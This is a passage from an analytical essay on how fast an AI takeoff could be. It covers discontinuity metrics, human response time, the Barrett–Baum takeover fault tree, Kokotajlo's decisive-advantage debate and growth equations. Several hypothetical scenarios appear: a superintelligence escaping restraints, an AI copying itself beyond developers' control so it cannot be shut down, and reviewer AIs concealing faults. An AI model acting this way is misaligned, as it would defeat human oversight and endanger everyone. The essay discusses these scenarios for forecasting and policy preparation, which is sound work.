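A follower of Christiano would ask why nobody has found this method, given the rewards. Byrnes replies that people sometimes miss simple, valuable ideas for a long time, as they did with wheels on suitcases. The example shows that this can happen, but suitcases never attracted anything like the talent and money that AI does. His challenge to believers in a smooth takeoff is a better argument. An AI that learns like a person could be made larger and faster, and copied a million times. If progress is to stay gradual, some problem that takes years to fix must hold the AI back at just the level where it is impressive but not superhuman,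 and Byrnes can't think of one.

Computing power is one candidate, and Byrnes's estimate of how much is needed is among the weakest parts of his case. He guesses that a human-level AI could learn and run on about one gaming graphics card. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take about 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a card. Byrnes could answer that most connections are not essential, but if he is wrong, the new method would need large data centres and could improve only as gradually as they are built.

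His premise about language models is also uncertain, as he admits. If they do reach superintelligence, a better method found afterwards will hardly affect the takeoff. If they don't, their smooth progress so far isn't evidence against him, because a different technology would cause the takeoff.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts looked for a way to compare jumps in things as different as ship sizes and chess ratings. The answer in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* was to convert each jump into years of progress at the previous rate:

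discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ previous progress per year − years since the last value.

Suppose an AI system scores 60 on an index that has been rising by 5 points a year. On that trend, the score a year later would be 65, but a new system scores 105. The extra 40 points equal eight years of progress at the earlier rate, so this is an eight-year discontinuity.

AI Impacts researchers called a jump moderate if it equaled 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it equaled more. They left out smaller jumps, and counted a jump as robust only if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

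AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty of them contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 63 events caused 88 such jumps in all. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain them.

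Nuclear weapons were among the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace notes that they relied on a threshold, the critical mass, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but they also followed a huge increase in spending, which fits Christiano's.

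Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump large enough to report. Chess programs improved so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a rating four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the program that made neural networks famous in 2012, was at most a few years ahead of trend in recognising images, though the researchers had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

These findings are weak evidence for a smooth takeoff, because a ten-year threshold is very high for a field that moves this fast. If computing costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimated, a ten-year discontinuity would be a sudden further fall by a factor of about a million. An overnight hundredfold fall would astonish the industry, but AI Impacts would score it at only a little over three years. For a takeoff that may last three years, it makes more sense to report every jump and compare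 it with the length of the takeoff.

### How measurement creates and hides jumps

Whether a development counts as a jump can depend on the metric. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, cut the time needed to send a 140-character message by more than two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The atomic bomb was an enormous jump in power per kilogram, but not clearly a jump in power per dollar. Likewise, an AI that suddenly solves a famous mathematical problem could be a jump in mathematics without being a jump in the share of office work that AI can do.

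The curve that researchers extend into the future matters as much. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace reports that it was around 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that headed for infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. If AI progress is already accelerating, the same takeoff will look sharp to someone who extends a straight line and smooth to someone who extends the accelerating curve.

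Jumps can also come from a technology that was improving steadily out of view. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further every few years after 1903, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one flew the whole way about four times as fast as the best liner. The record jumped by what would have been centuries of progress at the rate ships were improving, though anyone who followed aeroplanes could have predicted the jump. Byrnes's new kind of AI would overtake language models in much the same way, and the only warning would be its own progress on small problems, which few people would be watching.

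Sparse data can make acceleration look like a jump. Suppose the earlier index, which had been rising by 5 points a year, gains 5, 15, 25 and 35 points in the next four years. Even the last year's gain, which would have taken seven years at the old rate, is only six years ahead of schedule. But if nobody tests any system until the end of the fourth year, all 80 points appear at once, as a 12-year discontinuity. The formula can also miss a jump. If the index stands still for eight years and then rises by 40 points in a day, the discontinuity is zero, because the rise only brings the index back to trend.

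The biggest gap in the data on AI is the models that companies don't release. Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into this problem when they discussed Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had just announced. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared in a single day at a surprisingly high level compared with earlier coding products, and he specified that he wasn't comparing it with OpenAI's internal prototypes. Christiano saw it as part of a continuous trend, since such models improve steadily as developers make them larger, and he thought Codex was still almost useless.

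Suppose the best public models score 60 this year and gain 5 points a year, while one laboratory's private models also start at 60 but gain 20 points a year. After two years, the laboratory releases a model that scores 100. The last public record was 65, so outsiders see a jump of 35 points in a year, a six-year discontinuity relative to the public trend. Inside the laboratory, progress has been steady since the faster pace began.

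The reverse is harder to detect. A laboratory might jump from 60 to 105 in a month but, out of caution or for commercial reasons, release weakened versions that score 65, 70 and 75 over the next three years. The public scores would stay exactly on trend despite the jump.

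## Measuring takeoff against human response time

How much a takeoff's speed matters depends partly on how quickly people can notice it and respond. Some writers therefore compare AI progress with people's ability to respond, instead of with the calendar or an earlier trend. A laboratory that hides its best models delays people's response to them.

### No opportunity to intervene

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) defines a hard takeoff as one in which AI improves too fast for people to intervene, and a soft takeoff as one slow enough to allow significant intervention.

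Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The accident here is a superintelligence that gains control over humanity and causes a global catastrophe. For this to happen, an AI has to take off, and the resulting superintelligence has to escape any restraints that people put on it. The takeoff part of the tree has a hard and a soft branch, each with three possible causes:

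| What improves | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of hardware | The AI quickly exploits an abundance of computers that already exist | The AI gradually obtains more computers |
| Quality of hardware | The AI rapidly develops faster hardware | The AI gradually develops faster hardware |
| Quality of software | The AI rapidly develops smarter software | The AI gradually develops smarter software |

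Barrett and Baum acknowledge that the top right case may be unlikely. An AI that can get hold of more computers than its designers intended could perhaps get hold of most of the world's computers at once, which would make the takeoff hard.

Whether takeoff is soft or hard affects which safety measures can work. Some researchers want to train an AI towards safe goals as it grows, somewhat as parents raise a child, which requires a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, designers would have to build in safe goals beforehand. Enhancing people, for example with brain-computer interfaces, also helps mainly in a soft takeoff, because Barrett and Baum define a hard takeoff as too fast even for enhanced people to respond. They suggest that enhancement might work better against gradual improvements in hardware than in software, since people could control the equipment needed to make the hardware.

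Several researchers have argued that building the first self-improving AI earlier would make a soft takeoff more likely, because hardware and programming languages would be less advanced. People would then have more time to act during the takeoff, but less time before it to design a safe AI.

The model has only yes-or-no variables, which makes takeoffs of intermediate length hard to classify. A government might have time to close a data centre but not to pass a law, and it is unclear whether that counts as "significant" intervention. Barrett and Baum don't say how many days separate hard from soft, and no fixed number would work, because the threshold depends on how quickly people can respond. If enhanced people could respond to a three-week takeoff but ordinary people couldn't, that takeoff might be soft in a world with enhanced people and hard in one without them.

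### How much faster than people

A more general approach is to measure how much faster AI improves than people do, including people who use AI. Hanson had something close to this in mind when he debated Yudkowsky, since he expected people to keep up by using AI and learning from it. Sarma's point about perceived change is different because it concerned what people see happening around them, not what they can do.

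Suppose a laboratory's AI produces eight times as many research results each year as it did the year before, and human reviewers, with AI to help them, can check four times as many. The ratio of results produced to results people can check then doubles every year. Now suppose that the AI's results only double each year, but the reviewers get no help and check the same number as before. The ratio still doubles every year, so AI outpaces the reviewers at the same rate, even though it improves much more slowly than in the first case.

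If people's abilities rise almost as fast as AI's, even a very short takeoff could be manageable, and the main danger would be a single large jump. How long the takeoff lasts matters much more if people gain little from AI.

The weak point of this measure is the reviewers' AI. If it overlooks or conceals faults, the reviewers will check four times as many results without understanding four times as much. Someone who expects a hard takeoff could accept that AI will make people much more productive and still deny that it will help them control a system more capable than themselves. Productivity figures are a poor measure of the relevant human ability, which is noticing and correcting what AI does.

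### Eighteen months and nine months

It is simpler to calculate how much time people would have left. Suppose they need 14 months to deal with a dangerous capability, such as designing a pandemic virus: five months to detect it, six to agree on a response and three to carry it out. Suppose also that the capability appears on the first day of the takeoff and the response will work if it is complete by the last day.

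Governments would then have a response ready four months before the end of an 18-month takeoff. A nine-month takeoff would end five months before the response was ready, while governments were still discussing what to do, even though Bostrom would call both takeoffs moderate.

The assumed detection time may be optimistic. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of the 25 AI researchers interviewed expected owners to keep the systems most capable of advanced research for internal use, out of public view. If secrecy doubled the detection time to ten months, the whole response would take 19 months, longer than even the 18-month takeoff.

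The response might also have to be ready well before the end. Suppose that six months before AI becomes superintelligent, it learns to copy itself to computers that its developers don't control, and nobody can shut it down after that. In the 18-month takeoff, the deadline would be month 12, and a 14-month response would miss it by two months. Kokotajlo's point of no return is a deadline of this kind. The time to spare is therefore

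(time from the capability's appearance to the last moment when a response would work) − (time needed to respond).

The full length of the takeoff appears in this calculation only if people can still respond effectively until the very end.

### Rivals who can't catch up

Competitors of the leading AI project also need time to catch up before it becomes too powerful to resist. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even a soft takeoff might not give them enough, and that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to make complete world domination possible. By "soft takeoff", Kokotajlo meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a description he had heard from Christiano.

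He argued from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete. In a dogfight, modern planes would keep beating planes built 30 years earlier until the modern planes ran out of ammunition. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the rest of the world combined. If a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, he reasoned, a three-year lead should be enough when everything moves ten times faster, and about four months should be enough at a hundred times faster. Leads of that size are fairly common in the technology industry.

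No country took over the world in this way during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo attributed this to leaked secrets. England tried to stop its early industrial technology from spreading, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. He thought a company could keep secrets better than a whole economy, and that a soft takeoff would give spies only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

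Christiano objected that a project that hoards its inventions can't trade them for the inventions, equipment and energy it needs from other companies. It would therefore progress much more slowly than projects that trade. He did think that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company using AI to help it take over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than war.

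Kokotajlo himself found a more serious flaw, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leading project has 30 secret ideas and its rival finds ten ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If research speeds up tenfold, the rival finds 100 ideas a year and can close the same gap in less than four months. The faster pace reduces the lead needed for world domination from 30 years to three, but it also reduces the project's actual lead from three years to 0.3, so the project still has only a tenth of the lead it needs.

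This correction assumes that most of the acceleration comes from research that everyone can use. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind behind both cars provides nine-tenths of the acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks considerably. A leader that did most of its research itself, and kept it secret, could keep its three-year lead while the lead it needed fell to three years.

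The outcome therefore depends mainly on how much of the research one company does by itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. His assumption about leaks looks weaker now, because he said in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI laboratories thought the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated their companies.

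### A century of technology in ten years

Governments would have trouble keeping up even if no single project got far ahead. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They expect very rapid progress even without recursive self-improvement, and even if developers soon stop adding computing power, as long as AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. According to Forethought, the research group that published the paper, the amount of cognitive work AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year.

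If technology moved ten times faster than normal and institutions didn't speed up, a law that took three years to pass would arrive after 30 years' worth of technological change. The 14-month response in the earlier example would arrive after almost 12 years' worth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a period to force people to make many important decisions that are hard to reverse, including how to control highly destructive technologies, keep a few people from accumulating too much power, govern space and treat digital minds. They argue that people won't always be able to wait for a superintelligence they can trust to handle these problems, because some challenges will arise, and some opportunities to deal with them will close, before then. For instance, a small group might use AI to seize power a year before any AI could work out how to stop them. They conclude that people should start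 preparing now.

A compressed century measures technological progress in general, so it is not the same as a takeoff. Superintelligence might arrive in the first year of the decade or after the decade ends. The advice to prepare is better supported than the ten-year estimate. If clinical trials and factory construction slow new technology down, institutions will have longer to adapt. Even then, rules about who controls the most powerful AI might come too late if governments wait for the technology to spread.

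### The window for action

More than 20 researchers made a similar case in September 2026, warning in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close" (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

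Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of AI taking over all AI research, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that returns to research stay as high as recent estimates suggest, and that nothing else slows progress, such as a shortage of computing power or training runs that take months. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed. They say that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and conclude that governments must prepare in advance and activate their plans as evidence of benefits and risks emerges.

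Some human responses would fall further behind AI than others. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, so defences might keep pace. AI could also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, deliver and administer each dose of vaccine. The speed of AI relative to people may therefore differ a lot between fields, even within a single takeoff.

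As AI automates more of the research, people could also lose the chance to notice faults and the expertise to correct them. Chan and colleagues add that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, a concern close to Kokotajlo's. Rivals who expect this might act preemptively, so even the prospect of a fast takeoff could leave diplomats with less time.

They acknowledge several reasons why people might have longer to respond. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or computer security long before it is superhuman at everything. Experiments, supply chains and regulation might slow the effects of even a generally superhuman AI, and AI could speed up safety research.

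Chan and colleagues don't say how long the window would stay open. On their 18-month figure, a 14-month response that began on the day of full automation would be ready four months before progress became ten times faster, although progress would already have sped up considerably. That could be too late, depending on what AI can do by then. Their case for preparing early doesn't depend on knowing this, because a government that waits to find out may use up the months it needs to respond.

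### Different institutions, different answers

Someone deciding whether to start work on an emergency plan needs to know whether it will be ready in time. Comparing takeoff with response time addresses this question directly, while Bostrom's durations address it only roughly. Knowing whether takeoff is smooth or sharp isn't enough to answer it.

But no single response time applies to everyone. These figures are invented, and the last day of the takeoff is again the deadline:

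| Response | Time needed | In an 18-month takeoff | In a nine-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company stops its own training runs | 1 month | 17 months to spare | 8 months to spare |
| A government carries out a plan it made earlier | 5 months | 13 months to spare | 4 months to spare |
| A government starts without a plan | 14 months | 4 months to spare | 5 months late |
| Several countries negotiate and enforce a treaty | 36 months | 18 months late | 27 months late |

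By Barrett and Baum's definition, the nine-month takeoff is soft if a company's decision is enough and hard if the only adequate response is a treaty. A company may be the fastest institution to respond, but its decision to stop achieves little if its competitors carry on.

Preparation can shorten these times. In the second row, auditors working inside AI companies cut detection from five months to one, and a plan made in advance cuts agreement from six months to one. Carrying out the response still takes three months. With both changes, a nine-month takeoff leaves four months to spare, the same as an 18-month takeoff without them. Chan and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider embedded auditors, make emergency plans, and find safe ways to use AI in government.

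This is useful to a policymaker because it shows how much time each preparation would gain. It is less useful to a forecaster, because a nine-month takeoff changes from hard to soft even though AI has developed in the same way in both cases. Two people could agree about everything AI will do and still choose different labels because one expects parliaments to respond faster. A forecast should therefore state the takeoff's length and the response time separately.

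People can also lengthen the takeoff itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit might stretch a nine-month takeoff to 18 months, but governments would need time to agree on it and ways to check that companies were complying. A government could also abuse the limit by slowing down every company except the one it favours.

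Even a good estimate of response time would show only what institutions could do. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had time to act on a large scale and did, but not always in the ways that pandemic planners wanted. War games, which Chan and colleagues recommend for other reasons, could give a rough idea of how quickly officials would decide. They would be less informative about detection, because the players know that something is about to happen.

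## The growth equations behind the three speeds

Whether people can respond in time depends on how fast AI improves. That depends in turn on how much effort goes into improving it and how much improvement the effort buys. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* combines the two in a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that people and machines put into making an AI more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence requires. If one unit takes 1,000 researcher-years, 2,000 researchers add two units a year. If the workforce then triples while recalcitrance doubles, the AI gains three units a year. If recalcitrance rises sixfold instead, the larger workforce adds only one.

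A takeoff is hard if optimization power is enormous, recalcitrance is very low, or both. For example, an AI might need just one more insight before large improvements become easy. A takeoff is slow if each advance needs new science or new factories. A moderate takeoff could happen if AI takes over most of the design work but each new model still takes months to train.

After Bostrom's "crossover", the point beyond which most improvement comes from the AI itself, optimization power rises with the AI's intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit the assumptions that outside researchers alone would have doubled the AI's intelligence every 18 months, and that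 the AI starts by contributing as much effort as they do and contributes more as it improves.

### One equation, three shapes

A more general equation covers growth that slows down as well as growth that explodes. Let A be the level of AI, on a scale where it starts at 1:

dA/dt = k × A^(1+e).

The left-hand side is the rate at which A increases. The constant k sets how fast A grows at the start, and e describes how recalcitrance changes as AI improves. If AI does all the research, so that optimization power rises in proportion to A, then e is zero when recalcitrance stays the same, negative when it rises, and positive when it falls.

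This is how A grows when k is 0.5 per year:

| Year | e = −0.5 | e = 0 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With e = −0.5, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With e = 0, growth is exponential, and A doubles about every 17 months for as long as the equation holds.

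With e = 0.5, the equation is dA/dt = 0.5 × A^1.5. Dividing both sides by A^1.5 and adding up the changes since the start gives 2 − 2/√A = 0.5t, which rearranges to A = 1/(1 − t/4)². As t approaches four years, the denominator shrinks to zero and A grows without limit. For any positive e, A becomes infinite 1/(k × e) years after the start, here 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4. A quadruples in two years, then in one, then in six months. The intervals keep halving, so infinitely many of them fit into four years. This meets Kendiukhov's definition of a strong singularity, and mathematicians call the curve hyperbolic.

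### Why the shape does not fix the duration

It is tempting to match the three shapes to the three speeds, with hyperbolic growth as the hard takeoff. But the duration also depends on k and on how far AI has to go. Suppose superintelligence is at A = 100:

| e | k per year | Time from A = 1 to A = 100 | Bostrom's duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1,000 | 6.6 days | Hard |
| 0 | 1 | 4.6 years | Moderate |
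| 0.5 | 0.05 | 36 years | Slow |

Of the three takeoffs, only the slow one would reach infinity, in year 40. The hard takeoff has diminishing returns throughout.

Thorstad observes that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. He thinks this is why most writers who expect an explosion assume faster-than-exponential growth. But exponential growth with a doubling time of one week would increase an AI's intelligence a thousandfold in ten weeks. An argument against hyperbolic growth is therefore not enough to show that takeoff will be slow.

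### The returns parameter

There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so in recent models A usually stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given stock of chips can do with it. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Whether this speeds up progress depends on the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

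Suppose AI does all the research and r is 1. Each doubling of software quality then takes twice as much new effort as the one before, but the laboratory also has twice as many AI researchers, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, the effort needed grows less than twofold each time while the workforce still doubles, so progress accelerates even without more chips. If r is below 1, the effort needed more than doubles each time and progress slows down.

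Forethought reports a central estimate for r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It also cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that run from 0.8 to 3.5 in different areas of AI. The range matters a lot. This is what some of the values would mean if the first doubling took three months and software had no upper limit:

| r | New effort for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Result |
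|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times | The fourth doubling takes almost six years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | Every doubling takes three months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | Infinite after about 27 months |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 0.61 times | Infinite after less than eight months |

In this simple case, where researchers working in parallel never duplicate one another's work, e equals 1 − 1/r. The earlier example with e = 0.5 therefore corresponds to r = 2.

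Real software has limits, so Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden built a simulation in which returns diminish as software approaches them. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* concludes that the software explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress, but probably not more than ten, into less than one year. The result depends on how far away the limits are, which Davidson and Houlden estimated partly by asking people how much more efficient than the brain software could become. In an online discussion, one of the two researchers accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

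### Three explosions with different delays

The calculations above keep the number of chips fixed, so they describe only a software explosion. In the second of Forethought's three types, an AI-technology explosion, AI also improves chip technology. In the third, a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also build and run the chip factories.

Forethought expects AI to take over these kinds of work in that order. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies already have data on how their own staff do it. Chip engineers work at other companies and pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, which leaves little for an AI to train on. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

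| Explosion | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| AI technology | Many months to print a new stock of chips | About 75% | 18 factors of ten |
| Full stack | Years to build new chip factories | About 90% | 23 factors of ten |

The last column refers to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. Forethought calls the numbers very rough, and the chances don't account for human obstacles such as regulation or war.

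A full-stack explosion, in which robots can build everything that robots and chips require, is the most likely to accelerate but also the slowest to start. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, and any improvement in the robots raises the returns further, but the first cycle takes years. In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, the software and chip-design loops are too weak to accelerate alone, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. In its "bumpy" scenario, a software explosion fades after a roughly thousandfold gain, and slower industrial growth follows. In its "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking before progress can stall. Forethought considers all three fairly plausible.

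The paper argues that Bostrom's hard takeoff is very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes about three months. It estimates that effective compute could double at most once a day, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years. Even at that pace, exhausting all possible software improvements would take 40 days. But if superintelligence needed only a thousandfold gain, it could arrive in ten days, so the case against a hard takeoff depends on the delays at the start.

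### Generation time

The growth equation omits these delays. It treats improvement as continuous, but developers train one model and then use it to help build the next. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this stepwise process makes a true mathematical singularity much harder to reach than economic models suggest. The crucial quantity is the generation time, his term for how long each cycle takes.

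Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. The steps are so short that people often don't hear them, and a continuous equation describes the howl well enough. In AI, each step could last months or years.

Suppose every generation takes one year. By year 10 there have been ten generations, each of which has improved AI by a finite amount, so the level of AI, A, is still finite, however large the improvements are. For A to become infinite by a certain date, infinitely many generations have to happen before then, which is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

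The time each generation takes also has to shrink quickly enough. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4... of a year, the total time grows without limit, so no singularity occurs even if each generation is astronomically better than the last. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8... of a year, the total never exceeds two years, and AI capability becomes infinite by then even if each generation adds only one point. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time. He calls the other requirement boundlessness, which means that the improvements must add up to more than any finite amount, however quickly the generations arrive.

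The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions in 1985. Suppose AI researchers keep Moore's law going, and each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed at which they think. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, then a quarter, and computers become infinitely fast after four years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a quarter of a year, perhaps because factories need that long to make the new chips. The first five doublings finish at years 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4. From year 3.5 on, growth is exponential, at four doublings a year. By year 4, when Solomonoff's computers become infinitely fast, the computers in this case are 32 times as fast as at the start. By year 5, after nine doublings, they are 512 times as fast.

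Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research and would soon stop producing gains. Others take months, such as designing a better training process, or decades, such as replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines. He therefore pictures an explosion in phases. AI first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generation times can fall no further, AI grows exponentially again, at a much higher rate driven by machines, until it approaches some limit and levels off.

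Growth can also stay faster than exponential without an asymptote, the date at which a curve goes to infinity. Suppose each generation of AI always takes three months and squares the level of the last. Starting from 32, AI reaches 1,024 after three months, about a million after six, and about a trillion after nine. The growth rate keeps rising, but the level is finite on every date. Ord regards this kind of growth as the default for accelerating progress when improvement comes in steps. In continuous equations it occurs only in special cases, such as dA/dt = A × log A, which lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth.

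The usual economic models use the equation dA/dt = kA^(1+e), or an equivalent, so they cannot represent growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. (Ord writes the exponent 1+e as r, so his r is not comparable with Forethought's returns parameter.) If an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, these models would imply that a singularity was approaching. Ord points out that the pattern could continue forever without one.

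The length of takeoff depends much more on the height of the floor than on whether the curve would eventually have reached infinity. In Solomonoff's example, seven doublings take 3.97 years without a floor and 4.5 years with one. If superintelligence lay seven doublings away, removing the singularity would delay it by about six months, while a one-year floor would delay it to year 8. Ord does not claim that growth short of a singularity is safe. Even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year.

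Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that training time need not block continual acceleration. Better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient, which suggests that developers could keep speeding them up. This is a good reason not to treat three months as fixed. Generation time still has a floor, because nobody expects such improvements to continue forever, but today's generation times are weak evidence of where it is. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

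He also warns about what A measures. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and that length could go to infinity if AI became perfectly reliable at that type of task, even though it might still be unable to learn on the job or think creatively. Chess has a milder version of the problem, since programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a given player. A change of scale like this can turn a straight line into an exponential, but it can't create or remove a singularity.

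### When more researchers don't help

Waiting for one step to finish before starting the next also limits how many researchers can be useful at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell gives the example of a team trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A second team also adds little if it makes the same discovery as the first.

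Standard models allow for some duplication, but they assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell instead puts a ceiling on how much research people and AI can usefully do at the same time. Better tools, such as faster chips, accurate simulators and software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology, an explosion occurs later. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

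An r above 1 is therefore necessary for a software explosion in Trammell's model, but no longer sufficient. The ceiling is hard to detect in past data because, he thinks, a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. He proposes giving growing numbers of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when additional agents mostly repeat one another's work. His argument covers only the number of AI researchers, and research could also speed up if they became better at choosing experiments.

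### Thorstad's objections

Ord and Trammell ask what the feedback loop could do if returns were good. Thorstad doubts that returns will stay good for long enough. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he rejects the assumption that intelligence will then grow exponentially or hyperbolically until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

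Thorstad regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually ends. In 1960, a well-known model of world population predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. The model fitted past data well because population growth had been accelerating. But growth then slowed, and the projections he cites show the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

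His other main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. Companies obtained approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and for less than one per billion in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research also fell, by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research.

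As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, progress can still speed up in calendar time when ideas get harder and each improvement requires more work. This happens if AI adds researchers faster than ideas get harder. In the table for r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.8 times as much new effort as the last, so research productivity falls throughout, but progress accelerates because the workforce doubles each time.

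On that question, Thorstad's chip example supports the opposite conclusion. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of one. Forethought gets the same figure from historical data on computing power per dollar. Forethought adds that the figure would be lower for thinking alone, because chip research also needs expensive equipment, and that returns will fall as chips approach physical limits. Still, an industry with these returns is a poor example of diminishing productivity stopping a feedback loop.

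Thorstad's point about sustained growth is harder to answer. Estimating r from past progress doesn't show how long r will stay at that value, and Forethought's estimate of twelve factors of ten for software is partly guesswork. But a fast takeoff doesn't require growth to continue forever. Population growth accelerated for a very long time before it slowed. The question for AI is whether growth slows before or after superintelligence, and a short burst could be enough to get there if the remaining gap is small.

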